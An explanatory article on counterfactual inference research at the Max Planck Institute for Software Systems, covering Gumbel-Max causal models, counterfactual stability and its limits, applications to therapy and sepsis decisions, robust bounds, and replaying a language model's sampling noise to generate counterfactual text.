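# Counterfactual inference at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems: from past decisions to language models

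## Counterfactual questions and the Gumbel-Max model

A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a past case if one thing had been different. For example, a clinician in an intensive care unit might treat a patient for several days, choosing a drug dose at each step, without the patient improving. The clinician might later wonder whether giving antibiotics a day earlier would have helped. Average recovery rates don't answer this question because they describe patients in general. The clinician is asking about one patient in one particular week, including whatever was unusual about that patient but went unrecorded.

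Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez's human-centric machine learning group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Kaiserslautern, Germany, develops methods for answering such questions. He worked with Stratis Tsirtsis on sequences of medical decisions and with Nina Corvelo Benz on second opinions from experts. In 2024 the three of them, with Ivi Chatzi and Eleni Straitouri, applied the approach to text from large language models. Some members have since left, including Tsirtsis, who is now at the Hasso Plattner Institute according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's profile, *Stratis Tsirtsis*. The European Research Council funds the work through a grant of about two million euros over five years. The case for the work in MPI-SWS's announcement, *Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez awarded ERC Consolidator Grant*, is that people learn from limited experience partly by imagining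 how the past could have gone better.

A 2025 tutorial from MPI-SWS collects some of the evidence that people reason counterfactually. Professional pilots reporting a near miss tend to write down what they could have done differently, such as understanding the controller's words and not starting the landing, and then a resolution, such as always repeating instructions back. When a prescription harms a patient, people blame the doctor more if a better alternative existed. Michael Oberst and David Sontag, both at MIT, point out in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) that a patient who sues for malpractice has to show that proper care would have prevented the injury. Oberst and Sontag were not part of the MPI-SWS group, but the group took its central model from their paper.

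### Prediction, intervention, counterfactual

The MPI-SWS tutorial uses an example adapted from a textbook to distinguish three questions that people tend to confuse in ordinary speech. A robot flips a fair coin to decide whether a patient gets a treatment. The treatment prevents blindness in 99 patients out of 100, all of whom would go blind without it. The remaining patient has a rare condition that reverses the effect, and goes blind only if treated. Nobody can tell who has the condition.

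The robot treats patients half the time, and 1% of treated patients and 99% of untreated patients go blind. The next patient therefore has a 0.5 probability of going blind. This is a prediction, since it assumes no change to how the robot acts.

Suppose a doctor breaks the robot so that it always treats. The probability of blindness then falls to 0.01. The doctor has made an intervention, which means setting a variable to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes.

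Suppose a patient received the treatment and went blind. The counterfactual question is whether they would have gone blind if the robot had withheld it. Only people with the rare condition go blind after treatment, so this patient has it and would have kept their sight without treatment. Reasoning from the intervention probabilities alone would give the opposite answer, since 99% of untreated patients go blind.

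What makes the reasoning possible is a structural causal model (SCM), in which each variable is a fixed function of its causes and of a random noise term:

$$X_i = f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i)$$

Here $\mathrm{PA}_i$ stands for the direct causes of $X_i$, and $U_i$ stands for its noise, the unobserved random values that, together with the direct causes, determine $X_i$ in a particular case. The noise is the only source of randomness in the model, so once its values are fixed, everything else can be calculated. In the example, the noise consists of the coin flip and the rare condition.

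Computing a counterfactual takes three steps, which Judea Pearl, who developed much of this theory, named abduction, action and prediction. Abduction means inferring the noise from what happened (treated and blind, so the condition is present). Action means making the intervention (no treatment). Prediction means running the equations again with the inferred noise (no blindness). Often the observation only narrows down the noise, so abduction yields a probability distribution over noise values and the answer is also a probability.

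### Why the probabilities do not settle the answer

The example was easy because the equations were given. A real clinic has records and, at best, a randomised trial, which would show that 1% of treated patients and 99% of untreated patients go blind. Another SCM fits those figures exactly. Each patient has a hidden number $U$, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. A treated patient goes blind if $U \le 0.01$, and an untreated patient goes blind if $U \le 0.99$.

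In the model with the hidden number $U$, a patient who was treated and went blind must have $U$ at most 0.01. That is also below 0.99, so the patient would have gone blind without treatment too. Under the model with the rare condition, however, the treatment caused the blindness. Even a trial with a million patients would not help to choose between the models, because they agree on every frequency that a trial can measure, and no trial can both treat and not treat the same person.

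A counterfactual is identifiable if all models that fit the available data and the stated assumptions give the same answer. The counterfactual in this example is not identifiable. For outcomes with two values, the standard remedy is to assume monotonicity, which here means that if withholding treatment raises the overall risk of blindness, it never saves anyone's sight. This assumption excludes the model with the rare condition and, when the treatment also has two values, leaves a single answer.

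Oberst and Sontag wanted to work with outcomes that have many possible values, such as a patient's state described by several vital signs, and they knew of no equivalent assumption for such outcomes. They illustrated the difficulty with four categories whose probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and become 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under a different action. An outcome can be drawn by laying the categories end to end along the interval from 0 to 1 and seeing where a uniform random number lands. If the number lands in category 2 under the original action, the same number lands in category 3 under the new action when the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but in category 4 when the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. The order doesn't affect any of the probabilities, so it cannot be inferred from data.

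The outcome's switch from category 2 to category 3 is also odd, because the new action made category 3 less likely and did not change the probability of category 2. Oberst and Sontag looked for a mechanism that never produces such a switch.

### The Gumbel-Max formula

Their answer was to give a causal reading to an old sampling trick. In a Gumbel-Max SCM every category gets its own noise value, and the outcome is the category with the largest sum of log-probability and noise:

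$$Y = \arg\max_j \{\log P(Y=j \mid \mathrm{PA}) + U_j\}, \qquad U_j \sim \mathrm{Gumbel}(0,1)$$

The noise values are independent, and each has the cumulative distribution function $\exp(-\exp(-x))$. If a number $u$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then $-\log(-\log u)$ has this distribution.

It is not obvious that this gives back the probabilities that went in. A change of variable makes it easier to see. The quantity $E_j = -\log u_j$ behaves like the waiting time for an alarm that rings at an average rate of once per minute. The score of category $j$, with probability $p_j$, is then

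$$\log p_j - \log E_j = -\log(E_j / p_j)$$

so the largest score belongs to the category with the smallest $E_j/p_j$. That ratio is the waiting time for an alarm with rate $p_j$. When several independent alarms run together, each is the first to ring with a probability equal to its share of the total rate. The rates here sum to 1, so category $j$ wins with probability exactly $p_j$.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024), by a separate team, shows that among methods that add noise to scores and pick the largest, the noise must be Gumbel if the results are to match a language model's own probabilities. The team traces this family of methods to a 1927 model of human choice by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who used normally distributed noise. But the family is itself a choice, since the method that uses segments along an interval does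 not belong to it, and the team acknowledges that its case for the family is an "appeal to precedent".

Applying the formula to a past case requires noise values consistent with what happened. Oberst and Sontag give two ways of sampling them. The simpler way is to draw full sets of Gumbel values and keep only those that would have produced the observed category, which wastes many draws when that category was unlikely. The better way uses the fact that the highest score is independent of which category has it and follows a standard Gumbel distribution. One draws the highest score first and assigns it to the observed category, then draws every other category's score from its own shifted Gumbel distribution, cut off at the highest score so that it stays lower. Subtracting each category's log-probability from its score gives the noise values.

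Adding the noise to the new log-probabilities and taking the largest sum then gives the counterfactual outcome. Repeating the process many times gives the probability of each counterfactual outcome. If a computer drew the original outcome and kept its random numbers, as a language model's software can, the noise is already known and one run is enough.

### Counterfactual stability

The property that Oberst and Sontag wanted, and proved for this model, is counterfactual stability. Let $p_i$ be the probability of category $i$ under the original conditions and $p'_i$ its probability under the intervention. If $i$ was the observed outcome, then for every other category $j$,

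$$\frac{p'_i}{p_i} \ge \frac{p'_j}{p_j} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(\text{counterfactual outcome} = j) = 0$$

In words, the outcome can switch to an alternative only if that alternative gained probability relative to the observed outcome. Since $i$ won originally, $\log p_i + U_i > \log p_j + U_j$. For $j$ to win after the intervention with the same noise, $\log p'_i + U_i < \log p'_j + U_j$ must also hold. Subtracting the first inequality from the second cancels the noise and leaves $p'_i/p_i < p'_j/p_j$.

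Suppose A has probability 0.6 and B has probability 0.4, and the draw gives A. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) consider changing the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3. Under the Gumbel-Max model, the outcome would certainly still be A, because A became more likely and B less likely. A fresh draw from the new probabilities would give B with probability 0.3.

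If the probabilities instead become 0.3 and 0.7, B is more likely relative to A than before, so every case that was B stays B, but a case that was A may switch. Every A in the new situation must therefore come from a case that was A before. Those cases make up 0.6 of the total, and A now has probability 0.3, so 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 of them stay A and the rest switch to B.

| Original draw | Share of cases | Chance of A after the change to 0.3 and 0.7 | Contribution to A |
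|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.3, the probability that a fresh draw gives A, whatever happened before. If the noise from the first draw is kept instead, knowing that A came up the first time raises the probability to 0.5, because it is evidence that the noise favoured A.

Stability and the probabilities together determine the answer when there are two categories, but usually not when there are more. The Gumbel-Max formula then gives counterfactual probabilities that stability leaves undetermined. In the example with four categories, stability implies only that an observed 2 either stays 2 or becomes 4. Under the Gumbel-Max model, it stays 2 with probability 0.77.

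Oberst and Sontag state that data cannot test assumptions such as stability, or distinguish the Gumbel-Max mechanism from any other mechanism with the same probabilities. The group's papers mostly repeat this point, but their wording is sometimes too strong. For example, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) write in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* that the model "allows us to reliably estimate the counterfactual outcome". The estimate is reliable if the world works like a Gumbel-Max SCM, but otherwise it can be precise and wrong.

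Stability gives the wrong answer for the blind patient in the group's own tutorial. Blindness has probability 0.01 with treatment and 0.99 without, so stability requires that a patient who went blind after treatment would also have gone blind without it. By construction, this patient would have kept their sight, because a hidden condition reverses the effect of the treatment in some patients. If the clinic could test for the condition, the model could include it as a cause and would give the right answer. A doctor therefore has to judge whether unmeasured reversals of this kind are likely, which takes medical knowledge that outcome data alone cannot provide.

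Data can help in at least one setting, where experts each label the same case without conferring. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2022) study this setting in *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions*, though they call stability "an axiomatic requirement" in general. Because the experts don't confer, what a second expert would have said if asked is the same as what that expert does say when both give an opinion, so cases with two opinions can be used to check the counterfactual. On 20,426 expert predictions about 1,560 images, a version of the Gumbel-Max model that gives similar experts the same noise inferred second opinions more accurately than its non-causal counterpart. The clinician's question can't be checked this way, because no one can observe the same patient's week twice.

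Oberst and Sontag wanted to use counterfactuals to find faults in treatment policies (rules that choose a treatment for each patient state) that a computer had learned from records. This use did not require every counterfactual to be true. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, scoring +1 for a discharge and −1 for a death. They hid blood glucose and diabetes from the learning algorithm. Across 100 repetitions, the learned model of patient dynamics predicted an average score of 0.81 for the learned policy. The policy's actual score in the simulator was −0.27, compared with 0.31 for the simulated physicians.

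Replaying individual patients with their inferred noise gave an equally optimistic average, since the replays relied on the same faulty model. But the replays also identified specific patients, about one in ten, who had died but would most likely have lived under the new policy, according to the model. A doctor can check such a prediction against the patient's chart. The chart of one such patient showed dangerously low glucose at the times when the policy would have stopped all treatment, which revealed that the prediction was false and exposed the flaw in the model.

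## Finding what could have gone better in a sequence of decisions

Oberst and Sontag estimated how past patients would have fared under a treatment policy that a computer had already learned. A clinician looking back on a difficult case usually has no such policy and wants to know which few decisions mattered. Given one observed episode, such as a patient's course of treatment, Tsirtsis and colleagues searched for the actions that would have led to the best outcome while differing from the real ones in at most $k$ places. When $k$ is small, the clinician gets a short list of decisions to review.

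The team models treatment as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. At each of $T$ steps, the patient is in one of $n$ states and the clinician picks one of $m$ actions. The state and action also determine a reward, which might be higher for milder symptoms, and the outcome of the episode is the sum of the rewards. An MDP gives only probabilities for the next state, so the team adds the Gumbel-Max formula to supply the noise that counterfactuals need.

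### Counting the changes

For each step of the episode, the method infers the noise from the transition that took place. It then computes how likely that noise would have been to lead to each state from every other state and under every other action. If a patient improved in week 4, the probabilities for that week shift towards the state the patient reached, because the noise evidently made that state more likely. These probabilities, which differ from step to step, make up a counterfactual MDP. Its state includes both the patient's condition and the number of changes already made, because that number determines whether another change is allowed.

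Let $h(s, r, c)$ be the highest expected reward over the last $r$ steps, starting from condition $s$ with $c$ changes left. If $a^{\text{obs}}$ is the action the clinician really took at that step and $\tilde P$ is the counterfactual probability for that step, then

$$h(s,r,c)=\max\Big\{R(s,a^{\text{obs}})+\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a^{\text{obs}})\,h(s',r-1,c),\;\; \max_{a\neq a^{\text{obs}}}\Big[R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s',r-1,c-1)\Big]\Big\}$$

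The first option keeps the real action and all $c$ changes. The second uses one change now. Suppose one change is left. Keeping the real action earns 2 now and an expected 5 later, since the change is still available, for a total of 7. The best alternative action earns 3 now but only 3 later, for a total of 6. The method therefore keeps the real action and saves the change for a later step.

The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards, so the later values each step depends on have already been computed. There are about $nTk$ values to fill in, and each requires trying $m$ actions and adding up over $n$ next states, so the number of operations grows as $n^2mTk$. With 5 states, 11 actions, 20 steps and 3 changes, that comes to 16,500 elementary operations. Checking every action sequence with at most three changes would mean going through 1,159,201 sequences.

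The result is a policy rather than a fixed list of actions, because the observation only narrows down the Gumbel noise. After the first changed action, the patient could have ended up in any of several conditions, and the best next action may depend on which one.

The search uses probabilities for week 4 that already reflect how week 4 turned out, which the clinician couldn't have known when deciding. As the team notes, an episode can look suboptimal in retrospect even if the decision maker followed the best possible policy, so a suggested change may point to bad luck rather than a mistake.

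### Seventy-three courses of therapy

Tsirtsis and colleagues tried the method on data from 73 patients in a clinical trial for mild to moderate depression. Each patient had attended 10 to 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. For each session, the data included which of 11 themes the therapist had chosen and how severe the patient's symptoms were, on a five-level scale.

With three changes allowed, the expected improvement in total reward exceeded 3% for only 20% of patients. The team took this as a sign that most therapists had chosen almost as well as they could. But a model in which the theme of a session hardly affects symptoms would give the same result, whatever the therapists chose.

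For one patient, the expected gain was 9.5%. In 1,000 replays, the suggested changes clustered at three steps. The earliest was when the patient's depression had begun to worsen after a partial recovery. At that step, the method replaced sessions on cognitive restructuring (examining and revising negative thoughts) with behavioural activation (getting the patient to take up rewarding activities again). A clinical psychologist who had worked on the trial found this sensible, because restructuring is very hard with someone whose symptoms are severe.

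Her judgement makes the suggestion plausible, but she was describing common practice, which a therapist could have learned without counterfactuals. The 9.5% is a calculation under the model, and no patient went through the altered sessions.

### Vital signs and exact noise

Five levels of severity may be enough for a questionnaire, but blood pressure varies continuously. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, therefore replaced Gumbel-Max with a bijective SCM. In such a model, once the current state and action are fixed, each noise value produces exactly one next state and each next state comes from exactly one noise value. The simplest version just adds the noise:

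$$S_{t+1}=h(S_t,A_t)+U_t \quad\Longrightarrow\quad U_t=S_{t+1}-h(S_t,A_t)$$

If the model predicts an organ-failure score of 8 and the patient scores 10, the noise is 2. If the model predicts 6 under a higher dose, the counterfactual score is 6 + 2 = 8, so the replay has only one possible result and requires no sampling.

Bijective models are not identifiable in general. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that a narrower class, in which each vital sign has its own noise component, is identifiable, and they only use models from this class in their experiments. But the proof only compares models within the class. The additive model assumes that a patient who does two points worse than expected on one treatment would do two points worse than expected on any other. A hidden condition that reverses a treatment's effect, as in the example of the blind patient, violates this assumption as well as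 stability.

Replaying an episode is now easier, but finding the best one is harder. With five states, many action sequences lead to the same state, so the method can reuse earlier calculations. It can rarely do this with continuous measurements, because nearly every sequence leads to a different combination of values. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a method that solved every case quickly could also be used to quickly solve a large family of problems that have no known fast solution.

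They use A* search, which first extends the partial sequence with the highest reward so far plus an optimistic estimate of the reward still to come. If the estimate is never too low, the first complete sequence that the search selects is the best one. To get such an estimate, they assume that two patients with similar vital signs, the same treatment and the same noise will have similar vital signs at the next step. An upper limit on the future reward from one patient state then gives a looser upper limit for states near it. With 12 steps and three changes, there are more than 3 million possible sequences, and the search took about as much work as going through 7,355.

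The data covered 15,992 patients with sepsis and came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. Each patient's treatment was divided into four-hour steps. An action combined one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The aim was to lower the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, summed over the whole episode. With three changes allowed, the median improvement was 5%. For 176 patients, about 1% of the total, it was at least 15%.

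These figures should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, the search picks the best of millions of sequences according to a neural network's predictions, so it will tend to pick sequences for which those predictions are too optimistic. Oberst and Sontag's learned policy had excellent estimated results for a similar reason. Second, the method assumes that nothing unrecorded influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' progress. If doctors give more vasopressors to patients who look sicker than others with the same recorded measurements, the drugs will look harmful in the records, and a model trained on those records may predict better outcomes without them. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez present the patients with the largest gains as interesting cases for experts to inspect, which seems about right.

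The group has also studied events that happen at irregular times, such as infections in an epidemic. In *Counterfactual Temporal Point Processes* (2022), Kimia Noorbakhsh and Gomez-Rodriguez treat the observed events as candidates that passed a random filter, and they use a Gumbel-Max model to determine whether each candidate passes. By keeping the filter's noise the same and changing the rate of events, they can simulate how the same epidemic might have unfolded under, for example, stricter measures.

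### A case where data can test stability

In the study of second opinions, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez model each expert's opinion as a function of the case and of noise that the experts may share. They could check their counterfactuals against the truth because the experts had labelled the same cases without conferring. This was not possible in the therapy and sepsis studies.

The experts were 114 people who had sorted photographs into ten categories. The method trained a separate classifier to predict each person's labels, then used the classifiers to find pairs of people whose labels violated stability. It found 352 violations. It then split the people into 15 groups with no internal violations and gave each group its own noise. Some of the violations may come from classifier errors, but stability evidently did not hold for every pair of people.

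| Whose opinion the model inferred | Gumbel-Max with groups | Better baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 66.8% | 62.0% |
| Someone in the same group | 79.9% | 66.0% |
| Someone in another group | 45.1% | 55.2% |

The better baseline combined each person's classifier with statistics on how that person's labels co-occurred with other people's. It beat the Gumbel-Max model across groups because that model gives different groups independent noise, so the first opinion provides no evidence about the second. A simpler baseline that ignored the first opinion also scored 45.1%.

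Shared Gumbel noise thus works well for people whose labels fit the stability rule, and data can show who they are.

### Stability leaves several answers open

Oberst and Sontag had left open whether any model other than Gumbel-Max satisfies stability. Haugh and Singal (2022) showed in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* that others do. They criticised Oberst and Sontag, as well as the MPI-SWS group, for picking one model instead of considering them all.

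They also doubt that stability excludes the right counterfactual outcomes. In their example, an untreated patient has a bad, better or best outcome with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Treatment changes these to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Suppose a patient went untreated and had the "better" outcome. A doctor may be confident that treatment could not have made the outcome worse, but stability allows it, because "bad" kept its probability while "better" lost some.

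Under stability, the probability that treatment would have harmed this patient can be anything from 0 to 1/3. Only patients who would have the "better" outcome without treatment can have it with treatment, so 0.2 of the original 0.3 must stay there. The remaining 0.1 can move to "bad", to "best" or to a mixture of the two. The Gumbel-Max formula gives a probability of harm of 0.06, while the doctor's knowledge implies 0.

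Haugh and Singal instead compute the lowest and highest answers that any compatible model gives, adding stability or medical knowledge only where someone can defend it. They apply this method to a legal scenario in which an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for mammograms, the patient dies of breast cancer, and a court wants to know the probability that screening would have saved her. For one hypothetical patient history, adding stability did not raise the lower limit. Calculations for histories of ten periods took up to about two hours.

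### Bounds in place of a single number

In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) found formulas that make such limits quick to compute when the states are fully observed. They also give an example in which Gumbel-Max behaves strangely. A process in state 0 can move to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and it moves to state 1. The counterfactual question is where it would have gone from state 1, which leads to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6.

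States 0 and 2 had been equally likely, and neither occurred. Lally and colleagues argue that the observation therefore gives no reason to favour either, and that the probabilities should stay at 0.4 and 0.6. Gumbel-Max changes them to 0.35 and 0.65.

The change comes from the shape of the noise. In the previous section's alarm example, the alarms for states 0 and 2 both rang after the winner's, so both waits include the time until the winner's alarm rang. This makes the two waits more alike, and the state with the higher new probability wins more often. If the cases where state 0 or state 2 came up first are also replayed, the overall probabilities return to 0.4 and 0.6, so the arithmetic is consistent. But the only support for this particular split is the choice of Gumbel noise.

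The bounds without extra assumptions have a simple explanation. Let $p$ be the probability of what happened and $p'$ the ordinary probability of some outcome under the alternative action. The noise values that produce the first event make up a share $p$ of the total, and those that produce the second make up a share $p'$. The overlap between them can be at most the smaller of the two shares and must be at least $p+p'-1$. Dividing by $p$ gives

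$$\frac{\max(0,\;p+p'-1)}{p}\;\le\;\tilde P\;\le\;\min\left(1,\frac{p'}{p}\right)$$

With $p=0.9$ and $p'=0.8$, the counterfactual probability lies between 0.78 and 0.89. With $p=0.2$ and $p'=0.5$, it can be anything from 0 to 1. So the bounds are least informative when something unlikely happened, which is often when people most want an explanation.

To narrow the bounds, Lally and colleagues assume stability and counterfactual monotonicity. Monotonicity means that the outcome that occurred is at least as likely under the alternative action as it ordinarily would be, and that any other possible outcome is no more likely than it ordinarily would be. In the three-state example, this gives exactly 0.4 and 0.6. However, no data on single episodes can confirm monotonicity, and like stability, it rules out the truth about the blind patient. Without either assumption, the bounds for that patient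 are 0 and 1, which are correct but rule out no probability.

Lally and colleagues then looked for policies with the highest expected reward under the least favourable probabilities within the bounds. They compared these policies with Gumbel-Max policies in five simulated environments. The widths in the table are averages over transitions that the bounds do not rule out. The rewards use a different scale in each environment.

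| Environment | Width, no assumptions | Width, both assumptions | Worst case, robust policy | Worst case, Gumbel-Max policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, predictable moves | 0.10 | 0.08 | 346 | 304 |
| Grid, unpredictable moves | 0.65 | 0.55 | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen lake | 0.36 | 0.31 | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft | 0.19 | 0.18 | −99 | −221 |

The robust policies do better in the worst case because they are optimised for it. The size of the gap is more informative, especially for sepsis, where the Gumbel-Max policy could still do very badly even though the bounds at each step were fairly narrow. The drawback of the robust policies is that they are cautious. In the unpredictable grid, the robust policy kept to the observed actions unless it could guarantee an improvement. In one sepsis episode that had ended badly, the Gumbel-Max policy did better on average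 than the robust policy, though neither reliably improved on what had happened.

All of this assumes that the MDP's probabilities are known. In practice they have to be estimated, and *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) accounts for the resulting error. It replaces each estimated probability with a confidence interval and computes bounds that cover every MDP within the intervals. In the predictable grid, where the true value of a policy was 333, the average bounds were 249 and 387 with the exact probabilities, and 183 and 398 with probabilities estimated from 10,000 simulated episodes. The therapy study treated its estimates as exact, although it had 73 episodes, with fewer than 1,400 transitions spread over 55 combinations of severity and theme.

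The follow-up also fixes a target and finds the fewest changes that guarantee it in expectation, whereas the original search fixed the number of changes and maximised the reward. In one grid episode that had ended in a fire, a single change kept most replays out of the fire, but none reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60% reached it. Gumbel-Max often underestimated the number of changes needed, so a clinician relying on it might believe that one different decision would have been enough when the guarantee required more. The method does not account for hidden influences on both the decisions and the outcomes, which Lally and colleagues leave for future work.

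## Regenerating text with the same random noise

The medical studies had to infer the noise behind a patient's bad week and assume a mechanism, because nobody can record that noise. When a language model generates text, a program draws the random numbers, and whoever runs the program can save them.

A language model generates text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step, a neural network takes the prompt and the text so far and computes the next-token distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. A separate procedure, the sampler, uses random numbers to draw one token from this distribution and adds it to the text. This process, called autoregressive generation, repeats until the sampler draws a special token that ends the response. The software normally discards the random numbers as it goes.

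Suppose a model is asked for its favourite colour and answers blue, the colour of the sea, and we want to know how the answer would have continued if the colour had been purple. We can change the word and let the model continue from there, which is called interventional generation. But the sampler then draws new random numbers, so a different ending could come from the new word or from the new numbers. Chatzi and colleagues conclude that current models cannot, by design, reason counterfactually about their own output.

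This argument applies only to replaying the sampler, not to how well models handle "what if" questions about the world. A chatbot asked what it would have written may give a sensible answer, but that answer is a new text generated with new noise rather than the noise used for the original.

### Replaying the sampler

Chatzi and colleagues, who presented the work at the 2025 Conference on Causal Learning and Reasoning, describe generation as an SCM. Let $S_{i-1}$ be the text before step $i$, including the prompt. Then

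$$D_i=f_D(S_{i-1}),\qquad T_i=f_T(D_i,U_i),\qquad S_i=S_{i-1}\circ T_i$$

Here $f_D$ is the neural network, $D_i$ the next-token distribution, $f_T$ the sampler, $U_i$ its noise and $T_i$ the chosen token. The symbol $\circ$ means appending the token to the text. The team uses the Gumbel-Max formula for $f_T$, with one noise value for each token in the vocabulary.

To get a counterfactual, one replaces the text up to step $i$ with an edited version $\tilde s$ and regenerates everything after it with the noise values $u_j$ of the original run:

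$$S'_i=\tilde s,\qquad S'_j=S'_{j-1}\circ f_T\big(f_D(S'_{j-1}),\,u_j\big)\quad\text{for } j>i$$

In counterfactual token generation, the language model computes new probabilities from the edited text, and the tokens are sampled with the same random noise as before. Because that noise was recorded, there is no need for abduction, the step of inferring it from the original output.

The algorithm saves the state of the random number generator at each step and recomputes the noise from it when needed. In the software library PyTorch, this state takes 16 integers. Saving the noise itself would take about 128,000 numbers per step for Llama 3, one for each token in its vocabulary.

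Reusing only the original seed, the number that starts the generator, after feeding in the edited text would put the noise in the wrong places. Counting each word as a token, "My favorite color is purple" is five tokens long, so the first token the model adds is the sixth of the response. Restarting from the seed would give that token the noise originally used to pick "My". With the saved states, it gets the sixth set of noise values.

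If a run used this sampler, the replay is what the program would have produced, so the worry in the medical applications about whether the world works like a Gumbel-Max SCM doesn't arise in the same form. PyTorch's standard sampler implements Gumbel-Max, as Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. But the same network could run with a different sampler, which would give the same probabilities but different replays. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) proposes leaving the sampler's workings out of the causal model.

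Many systems also don't sample from the full distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens up to a total probability $p$. Both are easy to add to the replay, but the stability guarantee then no longer holds. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the sampler keeps the top two. C has very favourable noise but is excluded, so the sampler picks A. An edit changes the probabilities to 0.6, 0.18 and 0.22. A's probability has grown proportionally more than C's, so the choice can't switch from A to C under stability. But C has now replaced B in the top two, and its favourable noise can lead the sampler to pick it over A.

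### Captain Lyra and Captain Maeve

Chatzi and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct for a short fantasy story about a captain, with either a happy or a sad ending. In the original story, Captain Lyra has spent years looking for the Golden Isle, which grants one wish to whoever finds it. When she finds it and reaches for a chest of gold, the island fades away, and she realises that she has lost her crew and family for nothing.

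The team then changed "Lyra" to "Maeve" in the first sentence and regenerated the rest in two ways. With new random noise, the story diverged from the original after a few words. In this version, the island belongs to a sea goddess who grants eternal youth, and Maeve finds only a box with a riddling message about its price. With the original noise, the second sentence was identical to the original, and the third began the same way. After that, Maeve wishes for her lost love, a sailor called Eamon, who walks out of the mist, and the story ends with a kiss.

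The replay first departs from the original where "Lyra finally spotted the island" becomes "she finally spotted its shimmering shores". The noise at that step had helped to pick the token "Lyra", which became very unlikely once the captain was called Maeve. The token "Maeve" has its own noise value, unrelated to that of "Lyra", so the method does not carry over the choice to use the captain's name. The network then continued the sentence from "she" instead of "Lyra".

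Chatzi and colleagues take the new ending as a sign that the probabilities are sensitive even to small changes. That seems right, but one replay can't show that the model tends to give captains called Maeve happier endings. Other small edits to the same story had very uneven effects. Renaming the ship brought in a rival captain who defeats Lyra, while deleting the word "trusty" changed only the last few words.

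### Noise belongs to a position

Deleting "trusty" left the story almost intact partly because the replay resumes the noise right after the edited passage, whatever the passage's new length. The replay doesn't realign the noise within the regenerated text, so if that text gains a word, every later noise value applies to a different part of the sentence. Noise that helped to pick "island" may now apply where the text needs a verb, and "island" comes up one step later with noise that doesn't favour it.

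*Waste Not, Want Not* (De Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore, 2025) describes this limitation and offers a way around it, with the aim of making a model respond consistently to different wordings of the same question. In the earlier alarm analogy, the usual method resets every alarm after each token, while this one resets only the alarm that rang and lets the others keep running. The time left on an alarm that has not rung has the same probability distribution as the time on a newly set one, so each text still follows the model's own probabilities. But a word whose alarm was close to ringing at one step is still close at the next, so two texts can share words at different positions.

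They tested this on 300 questions and a paraphrase of each, using a separate model to score how similar the two responses were in meaning.

| Model | Separate noise | Same noise by position | Recycled noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 86.3 | 88.3 | 88.6 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 85.6 | 86.8 | 87.4 |
| Mistral | 72.0 | 78.6 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3 Base | 71.2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

Recycling added little for the two chat models, whose responses were already similar, and more for the base models Mistral and Llama 3 Base, which had no chat training. Recycling is also a different mechanism, so counterfactual replays generated with it would differ even though the next-token probabilities are the same.

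Each noise value is tied to a token as well as a position, and the same token can mean different things in different contexts. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) imagine a game in which a model picks numbered actions. The model meets a bear and picks action 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual scene it meets a lion, and action 2 means confronting it. Replaying the noise makes action 2 more likely, although one would expect a cautious player to stay cautious. The paper proposes classifying actions by meaning and carrying over the class instead of the token. The objection matters in practice because *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) already uses the Gumbel-Max sampler to infer what a model controlling another system would have done under a different instruction.

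### How close replayed text stays to the original

For a broader test, Chatzi and colleagues took 2,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and generated a short response to each with Llama 3 8B-Instruct and with Ministral-8B-Instruct. In each response, they replaced one random token in the first half and, separately, one in the second half, each time with another token that the model might plausibly have produced there. They then regenerated the rest of the response with the original noise and with fresh noise, and measured the edit distance between each new ending and the original. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, here adjusted for length.

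On average over the 4,000 edits, the replayed endings were closer to the original for both models and at every temperature tested (temperature controls how evenly the probabilities are spread). The same was true with top-k and top-p sampling, even though they lack the guarantee. Llama's endings stayed closer to the original than Ministral's under both methods.

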